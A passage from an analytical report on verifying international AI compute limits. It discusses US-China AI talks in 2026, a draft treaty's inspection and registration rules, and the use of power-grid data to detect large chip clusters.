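That list is of little use without inspections. The draft treaty allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so clearing the 55 suspects in the earlier example would take nearly three years if none could be cleared on paper. Every inspection also requires consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Either could block inspections on its own territory, which seems a serious flaw. A state that expects its rival to use that veto has much less reason to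 hand over its own list.

### Where governments, laboratories and researchers stand

No government has publicly proposed sharing grid data to verify limits on AI. As of December 2026, the United States and China haven't agreed on any limit that such data could check.

The US and China have started talking about AI. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later at the White House, Xi Jinping called for safeguards while Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes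 both official texts. The stated purpose in both is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", although the American text calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An incident channel depends on each government choosing to report, so accepting one is a much smaller concession than letting a foreign verifier read a meter.

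Other governments have done little more. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue, neither of which has inspection powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 56% of 127 records of prohibitions on AI don't specify who would detect a breach. None of the nine dedicated AI regulators in the study has a stated duty to monitor a prohibition. Governments that haven't decided how to detect violations in their own territory are unlikely to have a plan for detecting them in other countries.

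In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments on a slowdown, which experts assess in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the United States should pause only if China does too. He calls the chances of that "very low" but thinks "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Such a pause would depend on verification, because each country would need to know that the other had stopped. No laboratory is known to have offered its power readings as evidence.

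The researchers' draft treaty goes further than other proposals. It requires each state to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and update the register every 90 days, compared with 13 months in the American grid proposal. It lists power measurements among the checks at declared sites, but its articles on registration, monitoring of chip use and inspections don't require a state to hand over its utilities' records.

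Those records appear only in an appendix on finding chips. The appendix rates power monitoring "very useful" for international verification at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, and does not rate it below that. It rates power monitoring only "somewhat useful" for a government searching its own territory, presumably because police powers and sales records work better. By the tenth day of the agreement, verifiers would be investigating every site with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants.

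*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates power monitoring highly for a treaty, and compares it to the environmental samples that IAEA inspectors take at nuclear sites. Power data is weaker evidence than this comparison suggests, because a steady 10 MW load has hundreds of innocent explanations, while a particle of highly enriched uranium has few.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, use past cooperation to identify what the two countries could verify together. They argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two can cooperate. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union differed on a full nuclear test ban only over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted at least seven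 and the Soviet Union offered three, so the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal. A dispute over how many smelters inspectors may visit could similarly limit what an AI agreement covers.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising first on export controls, a smaller problem. Exporters already need to know where restricted chips end up, and the paper's methods include live video tours of data centres, directed by an auditor. Buyers who agree to these tours would reveal little more by also sharing the site's power readings, and the trial would show how well the readings match the number of chips. But the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen summit, so China is unlikely to see a trial tied to export enforcement as neutral.
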